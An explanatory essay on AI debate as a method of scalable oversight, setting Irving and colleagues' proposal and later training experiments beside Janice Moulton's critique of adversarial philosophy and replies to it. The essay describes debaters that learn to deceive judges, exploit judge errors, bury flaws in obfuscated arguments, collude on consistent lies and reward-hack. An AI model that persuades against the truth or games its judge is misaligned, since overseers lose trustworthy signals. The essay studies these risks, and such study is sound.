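# What adversarial training pressure selects for in AI debaters

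## What is AI debate, and what does training reward?

AI debate is a training method in which two AI models argue before a judge and each earns reward for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as an answer to scalable oversight, the problem of how a person, or a weaker model standing in for one, can supervise a system that knows more or reasons better than they do. In ordinary training from human feedback, a person compares a model's outputs and picks the better one. This works when the person can recognise a good output, such as a simulated robot's backflip, even if they couldn't produce one. It stops working when an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Debate gives a second model an incentive to find the flaw and point it out.

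Training rewards whichever model convinces the judge, and judges make mistakes. A model might learn to argue for true claims with good evidence. It might also learn to persuade regardless of truth, to exploit specific errors the judge makes, to build arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, or to attack other answers without getting better at producing its own. In a related dispute in philosophy, Janice Moulton argued in 1983 that adversarial norms distort which reasoning counts as competent. She was writing about philosophers, so her argument applies to AI debate only by comparison.

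### The game and the argument for honesty

In the 2018 game, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) writes the payoffs as probabilities. If the judge accepts the first debater's case with probability p, that debater's expected payoff is p and the opponent's is 1 − p. These payoffs sum to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same.

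Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line of objection and reply until it reaches a point the judge can settle unaided, without ever listing all the merits of each place. If both debaters chose their best reply at every turn, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

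The case for honesty rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." For example, suppose Alice misstates how many primes there are below a million. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false. Bob only has to point to a false count, while Alice has to split that half again and give another false count. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

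Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim holds generally, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Without help, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, computations that stay feasible as problems grow) can solve the problems in the class P. If one model supplies an answer to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP. With two debaters who play optimally, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a feasible amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

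That theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who reliably evaluates the last step. The 2018 paper acknowledges that its central claim is an empirical one for real judges. Its experiment used a small classifier as the judge, which had to identify handwritten digits from six visible pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate version, an honest player and a lying player, who both saw the whole image, took turns revealing the pixels. The classifier sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar. Both players chose their pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game, so the result applies to near-optimal play and doesn't show what a model would learn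 from the reward.

Theorists later had to narrow the guarantee because a debater with limited computing power can produce an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with an error that neither debater can locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) recovers a strong version of the guarantee for some questions. In its protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. The result covers questions that split into sub-claims so that small errors among them do not overturn the conclusion, and it defines correctness by the judge's verdict on the last sub-claim.

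Even a theorem about optimal play would not show which strategy a learning algorithm finds. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and are then beaten by a debater that goes back to lying. They also concede that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds similar to training it to deceive. They reject the obvious remedy of rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and because two models with a shared interest could collude on lies that sound consistent.

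### Training with debate and answering with debate

In the 2018 proposal, debate is used to train the model. After training, the model can give users its answer without a debate. A developer can also run debates when answering a question, to help a judge choose between two answers. In that case the debaters' weights (the numerical parameters that determine their behaviour) stay fixed, so the verdict doesn't change the debaters.

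Many experiments with language models have been of this second kind, partly because they cost less. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks without training any debater and treated the results as a proxy for training. They cautioned that the theory predicts accurate supervision only for debaters trained to convergence on the judge's signal. A judge that does well in such experiments may do badly once training rewards debaters for exploiting it.

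Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation* likens consultancy to ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

 The same paper, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), separates that situation from oversight whose purpose is to produce a training signal.

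Best-of-N sits between the two uses. The experimenter draws N outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one that scores highest with the judge, or with a model imitating the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used it to make debaters more persuasive without training them. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, extended it to both players in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each proposed solution, the group sampled many critiques and gave more weight to those that most lowered the judge's score for the solution. It then gave more weight to the solutions that held up best under those critiques.

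If this selection makes n random draws with replacement from a pool of N solutions ranked from worst (1) to best (N), it picks the solution of rank r with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Unlike training, best-of-N carries nothing over from one question to the next, and it can only select behaviour that the model already sometimes produces.

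### One step of training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model with debate on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) One model played both debaters under different prompts, an arrangement known as self-play. A training step ran roughly as follows:

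1. The model, as generator, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the solution and argues that it is wrong.
3. A weaker model, whose weights never change, reads both texts and judges whether the final answer is correct. It does so eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the remainder. Six votes out of eight give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
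5. The learning algorithm adjusts the shared weights so that high-reward solutions and critiques become more likely.

The researchers used an answer key to measure progress but not to calculate the debate reward. A wrong solution that wins six votes therefore earns the same reward as a correct one that wins six votes, provided that both follow the required format. A solution that breaks the format receives a negative reward however the judge votes. Among solutions that follow the format, correctness can affect the model's weights only by affecting the votes. Training pushes towards correctness if the judge votes more often for correct answers, but it pushes just as hard towards exploiting any systematic weakness in the judge, such as a preference for long critiques. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the measurement instead of doing the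 task better, and judge exploitation when the errors are the judge's.

Training methods vary between studies. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, sampled two speeches at each of a debater's turns, played out the rest of the debate from each, and recorded the judge's final confidence in that debater's side. They then trained the model to favour the speech that led to higher confidence. This reward also did not depend on which answer was correct.

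### Who may choose a position

Arnesen and colleagues assigned sides to the debaters, which is one of two main formats. The experimenter takes a question with one right and one wrong answer and gives each debater a different answer to defend, so one debater must always argue for a falsehood. This format makes judging easy to measure, but it departs from the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which both debaters choose their answers and may agree. They counted that freedom as a safeguard because no debater has to lie. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested an intermediate version called open debate, in which one debater picks an answer and the opponent must defend the other.

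In the other main format, a generator faces a critic, as in the mathematics training above. The generator can propose any answer, but the critic's reward rises only when the judge rejects that answer. When the answer is correct, an honest critic would have to concede and lose.

A generator can learn to raise its reward by finding better answers, provided the judge tends to recognise them, whereas a debater with an assigned side can only learn to argue more effectively for the answer it was given.

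### Three tactics with the same reward

The following numbers are invented for illustration. In a set of debates with assigned sides, the true side wins 70% of the time, and each debater argues it in half of its debates. Each of three available tactics raises a debater's win rate by 10 percentage points on average against an opponent who does not use it.

| Tactic | Gain on the true side | Gain on the false side | Average gain | Judge accuracy if both sides adopt it |
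|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic language | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 + 10 − 10 = 70% |
| Quoting evidence | 15 | 5 | 10 | 70 + 15 − 5 = 80% |
| Burying an error | 5 | 15 | 10 | 70 + 5 − 15 = 60% |

Each of these three tactics gains a debater the same amount on average, so training rewards them equally. The last column assumes that the effects add up when both sides use the same tactic. Emphasis then cancels out, quotation helps the judge, and buried errors mislead it. The first row illustrates a general point from Arnesen and colleagues, that if an easy tactic such as repetition persuades equally well for true and false claims, rewarding it should not improve judge accuracy.

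Real tactics may not combine so neatly. A model that can tell which side it is on might also learn to quote when it is right and bury errors when it is wrong. With the same numbers, judge accuracy would then be 70 + 15 − 15 = 70%. The honest side wins more than half the time in every row of the table, so a debater that can choose its position would do better arguing for the true answer. But the advantage of doing so shrinks from 80% against 20% with quotation to 60% against 40% with buried errors.

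### Win rate, judge accuracy and answer accuracy

Win rate is how often the judge sides with a debater, whether or not that debater is right. Khan and colleagues calculate it as the share of questions on which the judge picks the debater's answer. They then swap the sides and average the two results, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the known correct answer. Answer accuracy is how often the generator's own answer is correct. It matters most when users will receive the answer without a debate, and it doesn't apply when sides are assigned, because the experimenter supplies the answers.

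When a model debates a copy of itself with assigned sides, its average win rate is always 50%, however skilled or deceptive both copies have become. Researchers therefore match a model against earlier or later versions of itself. A higher win rate in those matches shows greater skill at winning, but judge accuracy may rise, fall or stay the same, as the three tactics above illustrate. Without an opponent, judge accuracy can fall as persuasiveness rises, which happened when Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive.

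Judge accuracy and answer accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generator starts out right on 60 of 100 questions, and that the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Judge accuracy is 90%. After training, the generator is right on 80 questions, but the critic has learned to persuade the judge to reject half the right answers, while the judge still accepts 10% of the wrong ones. Answer accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%, judge accuracy has fallen to 58%, and the generator's win rate has dropped from 58% to 42%. The generator can keep improving under this judge because the judge is still five times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

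Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. A judge that accepts every answer scores 90% if the generator is right nine times in ten. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge in their 2026 training runs with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for right and wrong verdicts on both correct and incorrect answers. It equals 1 for perfect verdicts and is close to 0 for verdicts unrelated to correctness.

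## What did Janice Moulton object to in adversarial philosophy, and how have others replied?

Janice Moulton objects that philosophers treat attack by an opponent as the test of all good reasoning, when it is a good test of only some. She first published this objection in "Duelism in Philosophy" (1980), but later writers mostly cite the version that followed, *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983, reprinted 2003).

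### Aggression and competence

Moulton starts with the word "aggression", which ordinarily means an unprovoked hostile attack and is not a compliment. But when people apply the word to men, or to workers in sales, management, law, politics or philosophy, they associate it with ambition, authority and competence. Nobody expects a salesman to attack his customers, so calling him aggressive comes to mean that he is energetic and gets results. Moulton thinks this is a confusion, because aggression may have no effect on competence. But if enough people take it as a sign of competence, anyone who wants to look competent has a reason to behave aggressively.

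Women then face a dilemma. People assume men are naturally aggressive, so they may credit a man with the trait even if he doesn't act on it, and they excuse him when he does. A woman has to act aggressively to be thought aggressive, but then people notice it sooner and dislike it more because it seems unnatural in her. Some may even see an energetic, capable woman as aggressive when she has done nothing hostile, and hold it against her.

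Some feminists had responded by encouraging women to behave more aggressively. Moulton instead attacks the link between aggression and success. She argues that someone who just tries to do good work may do as well as someone trying to beat a rival, and that when two people fight each other, a third may benefit. Hostility also makes enemies, which is a bad strategy in professions where a competitor may later become a colleague. Polite, hesitant speech can be powerful too, because it gives an impression of careful thought. These are observations about working life, and she offers no measurements of who succeeds. She then suggests that philosophers may have built aggression into their method because they had mistaken it for competence.

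### The Adversary Paradigm and the case for it

Moulton takes the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's account of science, which she contrasts with Karl Popper's. For Popper, a theory makes general claims of the form "all A's are B's", and scientists test it by looking for an A that is not a B. How anyone thought of the theory is not essential to the test. Kuhn replied that scientists work within a paradigm, a system of concepts, methods and shared judgements about which questions matter. They mostly extend the system instead of trying to refute it, and they give it up when a rival answers questions they consider more important. By the early 1980s many philosophers accepted something like Kuhn's view of science, but Moulton argues that they still applied the older view to philosophy.

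She calls the result the Adversary Paradigm. Under it, all philosophical reasoning is, or ought to be, deductive, so that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Philosophers defend general claims against counterexamples and look for counterexamples to the claims of others. Under this paradigm, the only way, or at least the best way, to evaluate work is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition, and the best way to present one's own work is to address an imagined opponent.

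According to Moulton, defenders of this method argue that a claim that has survived the strongest criticism is more likely to be correct than one that hasn't faced it. They say any milder test would give the claim an advantage, so the most extreme test is also the most objective. They admit that the method leads to mistakes, because critics overlook flaws and authors overlook replies, but they consider it the best available because nobody has a certain way of telling good philosophy from bad. Moulton replies that they treat "adversarial" and "severe" as the same thing. She thinks they are wrong to assume that any other kind of criticism must be weaker.

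### What the method misses

To debate, two people must share some premises and agree on what counts as relevant evidence and a good argument. This causes little trouble when they disagree about one isolated claim, but most claims belong to a system of ideas that support one another. A critic who attacks the system one claim at a time has to provisionally accept most of it at every step, including parts the critic rejects. Moulton thinks this slows thought down and can distort the view under attack.

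Even a successful attack may change very little. If a critic defeats one argument for a conclusion, the people who hold the conclusion can repair the argument or rely more on other arguments. People seldom abandon a system of ideas until they have another to replace it, so Moulton suggests that it could be more effective to leave the counterexamples alone, even when they are easy to find, and to show that other premises and data support a different system.

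Vague claims do well under the paradigm. Moulton calls a claim "programmatic" if it comes with a few examples that fit and a prediction that someone can develop a theory to cover the rest. When a critic produces a counterexample, the proponent can reply that the finished theory will deal with it. A philosopher who has already worked out the details cannot give that reply. Moulton saw many programmatic claims in epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of language. She also describes a common kind of paper that mostly attacks other views and ends with an unsupported conjecture of its own. Her example of a programmatic claim that philosophers abandoned is the theory of sense data, which holds that people directly perceive private mental items, not physical objects. In her account, nobody disproved the theory, and philosophers probably just gave up hope that anyone would work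 it out.

Moulton also objects that extreme positions get more attention than they deserve. Authors who must face the strongest opposition look for opponents who share as few of their beliefs as possible. Moral philosophers therefore address egoists who care about nobody else, and theorists of knowledge address sceptics. The most extreme opponent often denies that something exists, so philosophers argue that it does exist and don't describe it. Moulton finds plenty of arguments that free will exists but no positive account of what it would be. She also finds endless debate about whether God exists, while philosophers leave the question of God's nature to divinity schools. She doesn't count papers to support these sweeping claims. *The adversary paradigm*, a later blog post about her article, applies the same worry to teaching. It argues that inviting Holocaust deniers into a history course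 would make a fringe view seem plausible and obscure the questions that historians actually dispute.

In Moulton's account, the paradigm shapes which questions philosophers ask. In the philosophy of language, they ask what one can deduce from a sentence instead of what it means. In ethics, they assume there must be a single supreme principle, because with two principles a person could deduce conflicting verdicts about the same act. That rules out in advance the possibility that people can settle moral conflicts without deduction, or that some dilemmas have no guaranteed solution. Philosophers also dismiss egoism as a moral theory because an egoist wouldn't recommend it to others. This assumes that a system of ideas counts as a theory only if somebody can openly advocate and defend it.

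### Thomson's violinist

These restrictions matter more because, according to Moulton, reasoning that satisfies an opponent is not good enough for every other purpose. People also reason to work something out for themselves, to discuss it with others who share their outlook, or to persuade someone who hasn't yet taken a side. Reaching a conclusion may take quite different reasoning from defending it.

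Moulton's main example is a paper she admires, Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" (1971). Thomson grants her opponents the premise that a fetus is a person, then asks the reader to imagine waking up connected to a talented violinist with a rare kidney disease. A society of music lovers has plugged the two together because only the reader has the right blood type. The violinist will be well in nine months but will die if unplugged sooner. Thomson expects even her opponents to agree that the reader has the right to unplug him. If he needed only nine minutes, refusing might be awful, but the reader would still have the right.

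Thomson's violinist example refutes the claim that, roughly, nobody may disconnect a person who needs their body to stay alive, because a single exception makes a general claim false. Her opponents can therefore no longer argue directly from "a fetus is a person" to "abortion is wrong". But the example doesn't show that abortion is permissible. Some other difference between the two cases could make disconnecting the violinist acceptable and ending a pregnancy wrong, or the reverse.

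To construct the violinist example, Thomson had to pick out the features that her opponents considered decisive and find another situation that shares them. Moulton lists some of the features this leaves out. Pregnancy results from sexual intercourse, so guilt or loyalty may affect the decision. Its effects fall only on women, which helps to keep them powerless. The embryo may be genetically like people whom the woman loves. The birth may bring a helpless infant into a situation that nobody can manage, or cause shame and hardship for parents, friends and other children. It may be impossible to construct an analogy in which all these features interact as they do in life, because any case that had them all might just be another case of abortion. So someone who decided whether to have an abortion based on the violinist example alone could be reasoning badly, even though the example is an excellent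 reply to an opponent.

Blaming Thomson for not helping people decide whether to have an abortion would be unfair, and Moulton mostly doesn't. She says Thomson only tried to show that even if a fetus is a person, that alone would not make abortion wrong. Moulton criticises the discipline for recognising this kind of argument while ignoring the "very serious moral reasoning" of people who have to decide. Counterexamples can eliminate a principle or expose a gap in an argument, but they can't supply a better principle, give a positive reason for a conclusion or show how it connects with other ideas.

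### Was Socrates an adversary?

Defenders of adversarial philosophy can point to Socrates, whose method of questioning in Plato's dialogues scholars call the elenchus. The term is usually translated as "refutation", but Moulton thinks this is misleading because an elenchus works only if the other person comes to see the mistake. Socrates looks for premises that his partner accepts and shows that they conflict with the partner's original belief. He wants to loosen a cherished conviction so that the person can inquire with a more open mind.

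Under the Adversary Method, by contrast, a debater only has to show that the other side is wrong, whether or not the other side agrees. This is a poor way to change the loser's mind. People who lose a public debate can blame their own performance instead of their belief, and may even hold the belief more strongly afterwards because they feel the other side didn't do it justice.

Moulton concludes that Socrates was a playful teacher, and that readers took him for a sarcastic debater because they could no longer imagine philosophy done any other way. She cites the *Meno*, where he contrasts friendly conversation with quarrelling, and the *Euthydemus*, where his manner is unlike his opponent's jeering. In the dialogues he also jokes and flirts to draw in reluctant partners. She acknowledges that many scholars read him as ironic and insincere. His partners do sometimes get angry, which she attributes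 to their losing ideas they cherished.

Moulton contrasts Socrates with debaters, although both argue from the other side's premises, which she counts as a weakness in debaters. The difference is that in an elenchus both people have to accept the premises, whereas a debater may adopt them only for the sake of argument.

### Her alternatives

Moulton recommends asking how an argument fits into a larger system of ideas. A philosopher who reads Descartes' proofs of God's existence can check whether they are valid, but can also ask why it mattered to prove that God exists, how Descartes' idea of God relates to his ideas of causation and matter, and which plausible premises would turn a weak proof into a good one. Historians of philosophy and science already work this way.

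Moulton also suggests, more radically, that some reasoning may require experience. In her example, perhaps people who have little control over their lives find that belief in God helps them understand the world and keep going, while people who feel in control have no such need. The belief might then be rational for the first group and not for the second, and no argument between them would settle the matter. Moulton doesn't claim that the example is true. It offers a reason why some people believe in God, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true or how anyone should evaluate a belief that rests on experience they haven't had.

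Neither proposal would abolish debate. "My objection to the Adversary Method is to its role as a paradigm," Moulton writes. If it were one procedure among many, she might object only that hostility is unlikely to bring out the best reasoning. Hicks (2013) complains in *The Adversarial Method* that later discussions of combative philosophy failed to mention Moulton, and lists this concession first among the points they missed. Since Moulton can accept that opponents catch errors, a defender of the paradigm has to show that opposition is the best test for every kind of philosophical work.

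### Is philosophy's combativeness its own?

Rooney (2010), in *Philosophy, Adversarial Argumentation, and Embattled Reason*, accepts many of Moulton's criticisms of the method but separates them from the question about women. The arguments about systems of ideas and counterexamples would stand even if men and women were equally comfortable with combative argument. Rooney also reports Jean Grimshaw's 1987 objection that Moulton sometimes shifts from the relation between the people in a discussion to the relation between a person and a theory. Friends can criticize a theory harshly while remaining friendly to each other. Showing that seminars are hostile therefore doesn't show that philosophers rely too much on counterexamples, or vice versa.

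Rooney compares the share of women in philosophy with their share in law. In 2009 women made up about 20% of academic philosophers in the United States and Britain, compared with around 40% of academic staff in most other humanities and social sciences. Yet close to half of new law students in many places were women, even though law is built on adversarial argument. If such argument were enough to keep women away, law should have the same problem, so Rooney infers that philosophy has a form of adversariality of its own. She doesn't attribute the shortage of women in philosophy to women thinking differently, a claim she finds poorly supported. She had taught deductive proofs to hundreds of students and seen no difference between the sexes.

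Rooney's explanation comes from the history of philosophy. Philosophers have often pictured reason as masculine and under attack from something feminine, such as passion, instinct or the body. Aristotle compared the rational and irrational parts of the soul to husband and wife, and Locke likened eloquence to "the fair sex" when he warned readers against figurative language. If reason is pictured as a man defending himself, argument becomes a battle, and losing becomes a failure of manhood. Rooney has watched male philosophers fight interminably over points that seemed minor or irrelevant, and she thinks this picture helps explain why.

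This account takes up Moulton's charge about aggression and competence and proposes a cause for the problem she describes. The quotations show that the imagery was common, but it is harder to show that it affects how philosophers behave now. Rooney also cites a finding that seems to count against the idea that philosophy is special. Olivia Frey examined papers published between 1977 and 1985 in *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association, and found some version of the adversarial method in all but two. Literary studies nonetheless attracts far more women than philosophy does.

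### Does arguing always create an opponent?

Trudy Govier approached the matter from the theory of argument. *Argument Adversariality and Controversy* (1998) notes that people describe arguments in friendly terms, such as support and foundations, as well as in military ones, so the choice of metaphor can't settle whether argument is adversarial underneath. Her 1999 book tried to settle it with a chain of steps, which Govier (2021), in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, restates and reassesses. In paraphrase, it runs:

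1. I hold some claim, X.
2. So I think that X is correct.
3. So I think that not-X is incorrect.
4. So I think that anyone who holds not-X is mistaken.
5. If I have to argue for X, I will be arguing against not-X.
6. On this question, people who hold not-X are my opponents.

Govier marked the last two steps with question marks. The chain rests on the idea that anyone who asserts something is committed to denying whatever is incompatible with it. She calls this minimal adversariality, and it requires no ill will. She calls the rest ancillary adversariality: hostility, name-calling, dogmatism, intolerance and the distortion of other people's views. Philosophers can avoid all of these and still disagree.

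The distinction addresses Moulton's point about hostile conditions but not most of her other objections. A courteous critic can still attack claims one at a time, write only for sceptics and offer nothing but counterexamples.

Rooney doubts that the two kinds can be kept separate. She objects from the fourth step onwards, where "your belief is mistaken" becomes "you are wrong". If two people are weighing each other's evidence, she asks, why not say that they argue with each other's views instead of against them? If one of them is persuaded to give up a false belief for a true one, that person has lost in the language of battle, even though only that person has learned something. Rooney objects to the words "win" and "lose" more because she thinks they misdescribe what a good argument achieves than because they are impolite.

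Govier now calls her own model flawed. Even its first step can fail, because a person may argue for a claim just to see how well it can be supported. She also withdraws her general advice to be polite, because norms of politeness penalise women for forceful objections that people accept from men, and because not every culture treats directness as respectful. But she keeps her conclusion and gives it a different basis. She now argues that anyone who offers an argument is trying to support a conclusion, and that doing so seriously requires dealing with objections to it. Arguing therefore involves opposition between claims even when nobody present disagrees.

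Other philosophers define adversarial argument differently. Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, argues that people cannot choose their beliefs at will, and that beliefs have drawbacks because they affect how people feel and act. Giving someone good evidence therefore changes them in a way they can't control. By this definition, even arguments that involve agreement can be adversarial, and even the gentlest elenchus is. The definition is too broad to count against Moulton, who was objecting to a particular way of arguing. Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby, by contrast, hold that people who inquire or deliberate together only need to cooperate.

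Stevens and Cohen (2021), in *Angelic devil's advocates and the forms of adversariality*, treat the devil's advocate as a middle case, a cooperative person who takes the opponent's role for the sake of the argument. Someone has to raise objections, because people who argue only for their own side easily persuade themselves that the balance of reasons favours it. As Govier reports their view, the ideal advocate would be judicious and never go too far, but real people can't fully live up to that because they are biased and closed-minded too. Their example separates opposition from hostility, as Govier does, and also separates both from the desire to win.

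### Fault-finding as training

Scott Aikin defends adversarial argument but concedes part of Moulton's case. In earlier work, which he and Lucy Alsip Vollbrecht summarise in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), he defends the use of military vocabulary for argument. He argues that people can wage war justly or unjustly, and that words like "attack" and "defence" help to describe what has gone wrong when an arguer misbehaves but don't cause the misbehaviour. He also argues that the goal of argument is cooperative but that reaching it requires logical opposition, which an arguer can direct at a hypothetical critic instead of a real person.

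Fallacy theory, the study of how arguments go wrong, takes up most of the time in many courses on informal reasoning. Catherine Hundleby and Rooney objected that such courses teach students to label bad arguments but not to build good ones or repair weak ones. In *A Modest Defense of Fallacy Theory*, Aikin (2016) calls this the negativity problem and concedes it. Taught by itself, he writes, fallacy theory "yields sharks, not arguers". He says that students leave such a course asking whether there are any good arguments at all, and that they can only accuse their uncles of fallacies when they go home for Thanksgiving.

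This bears on Moulton's charge that counterexamples rule out conclusions without constructing any. Aikin proposes keeping the vocabulary of criticism and teaching it alongside ways to manage and calm a dispute. His proposal is compatible with Moulton's position, since she asked for room for other methods and never proposed banning the adversarial one. His evidence is what teachers see in their classrooms. It suggests that people trained to find faults practise little else, but it can't show how large the effect is.

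### Opponents as a check on error

Joseph Heath gives the method a more thorough defence in *Adversarialism in Philosophy*, an essay about the questions that follow a research talk. In philosophy, nearly every question is a version of "here's why I think you're wrong". Heath distinguishes this custom from rudeness by comparing philosophers with surgeons, who in his experience shout and swear at each other but ask speakers only easy questions and save their real opinions for the hallway.

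Heath thinks philosophers need to challenge one another's views because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's own view. In Peter Wason's "2, 4, 6" test, people have to guess the rule behind that sequence by proposing others, and they tend to propose only sequences that fit their first guess. Medical research has controls, study designs and referees to catch such errors, so surgeons feel able to go easy on speakers. They ask much harder questions when they review the treatment of hospital patients, where no other check exists. Philosophers have no experiments to correct them. Heath admits that he makes almost no effort to look for evidence against his own views, and he relies on colleagues who enjoy doing it for him.

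This bears on the case Moulton reported for the paradigm, and it exposes a gap in her alternatives. Placing an argument within a larger system may help philosophers understand it, but she doesn't explain how doing so would stop them from noticing only what fits. Heath does grant much of what she says about construction. He finds that economists sometimes suggest how to improve a model, while philosophers "never have any positive suggestions". He describes philosophy as a discipline that creates problems rather than solving them, and he wants it to remain so.

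Heath's best example is also milder than the practice he defends. A colleague had argued that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms really judges laws by their consequences, although it reads as a list of duties. Heath asked how someone would have to word a right to rule out this interpretation. The colleague was stumped and later said that he had never thought about it. Heath had exposed the oversight without trying to defeat him. The example supports Heath's view that philosophers need critics, but it doesn't show that the critics need to be adversaries.

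Heath and Rooney draw opposite conclusions from the fact that law is highly adversarial but doesn't seem to deter many women. Heath doubts that adversarial customs explain women's absence from philosophy. Rooney would reply that the customs differ between the two fields. The comparison with law can't settle the disagreement, because it shows only that adversarial argument in general isn't enough to keep women out of a field.

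Timothy Williamson defends adversarial philosophy as a check on powerful speakers. In IAI's *Should We Do Philosophy In Dialogue or Debate?*, he compares the questions after a philosophy lecture to a chess match, except that there is no referee and the two sides may disagree about which moves are legal. He accepts that this can silence people who lack confidence, and that confidence is a poor guide to insight. But he argues that if organisers discourage sharp questions, eminent speakers can get away with bad arguments. He recalls a scholar who told a student society that taking Nietzsche seriously makes a person's life radically unconventional. An undergraduate asked why, in that case, he was a professor giving a conventional lecture. Everyone else in the room saw the relevance of the question, but the scholar said huffily that he didn't.

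The story supports Williamson's point that a sharp question lets a junior person challenge a senior one. It also fits Moulton's distinction between showing an audience that someone is wrong and convincing that person. Williamson adds that twenty years later the scholar was still in the same department and publishing academic books on the same themes.

Amanda McBride, who helps to run a community philosophy group in Newcastle, raises the objection about hostility in The Philosopher's *Doing Philosophy*, an exchange about Williamson's book of that name. She argues that criticism may upset people and shut down their thinking, and that pride makes it hard for academics to say "you're absolutely right", which members of her group often say. Williamson replies that if they often say it, they must often hear objections. He agrees that harshness and aggression are unproductive, but thinks people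 easily confuse them with clarity, which makes a criticism easier to learn from even when it is unwelcome.

### When opposition suits the situation

Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that the right amount of opposition depends on what the arguers want. She defines two people as adversaries if each actively pursues an interest that conflicts with the other's. Two mathematicians who both want a correct proof are not adversaries in this sense, even if one looks for errors in the other's work, because the criticism is a form of cooperation. But if they are also competing for the same job, they have a reason to try to outdo each other, and institutions may need rules and customs to keep that rivalry from harming the inquiry.

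Dutilh Novaes agrees with Moulton that adversarial argument is a poor general model for the pursuit of knowledge, but her view gives less support to the hope that philosophers, or anyone else, could do without it. Where interests already conflict, as they do in many disputes about justice, a demand for cooperative argument can hide the conflict and help whoever benefits from the present arrangement. Asking both sides for the same restraint would favour the side that already has its way, so she suggests that the more powerful side should generally argue less combatively, while the weaker side may need to be more forceful.

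## Does training to win help a judge find the truth?

Assigning sides in a debate creates the kind of conflict of interest that Dutilh Novaes describes. Researchers have used this format to test whether a judge becomes more accurate as the debaters get better at winning. In a 2024 experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge answered questions about stories it couldn't read, and training the debaters to win raised its accuracy by four percentage points. The benefit of debate has been smaller and less consistent when the judge can see everything the debaters see.

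### Judging a story without reading it

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and the debate. One answer is correct and the other is the wrong answer that human annotators found most tempting, so a judge that guesses will be right half the time. Debaters may quote the story. Software marks a quotation as genuine if its words match the text, and the judge is told to trust only those quotations.

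Julian Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, explains why researchers hide the story from the judge. They ultimately want debate to help people judge answers that nobody can check, but without an answer key they couldn't tell whether it had worked. They therefore test whether debate can bring a less informed judge up to the level of an expert, who in this case is someone who has read the story.

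The earliest experiments on these stories used people as debaters. Debates of one or two turns didn't help judges who had little time to look at the story. Michael and his colleagues then hired half of New York University's debate team and gave the judges no access to the story. Those judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But the benefit of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Debate seemed to need skilled debaters, so researchers began to vary the debaters' skill.

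### Skill as win rate

These papers define a debater's skill as its win rate. Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, wrote in an online discussion that "more persuasive" in their paper means "a higher win rate in debate". *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which evolves debate strategies, uses the same definition.

To compare many debaters, researchers convert their win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

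1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

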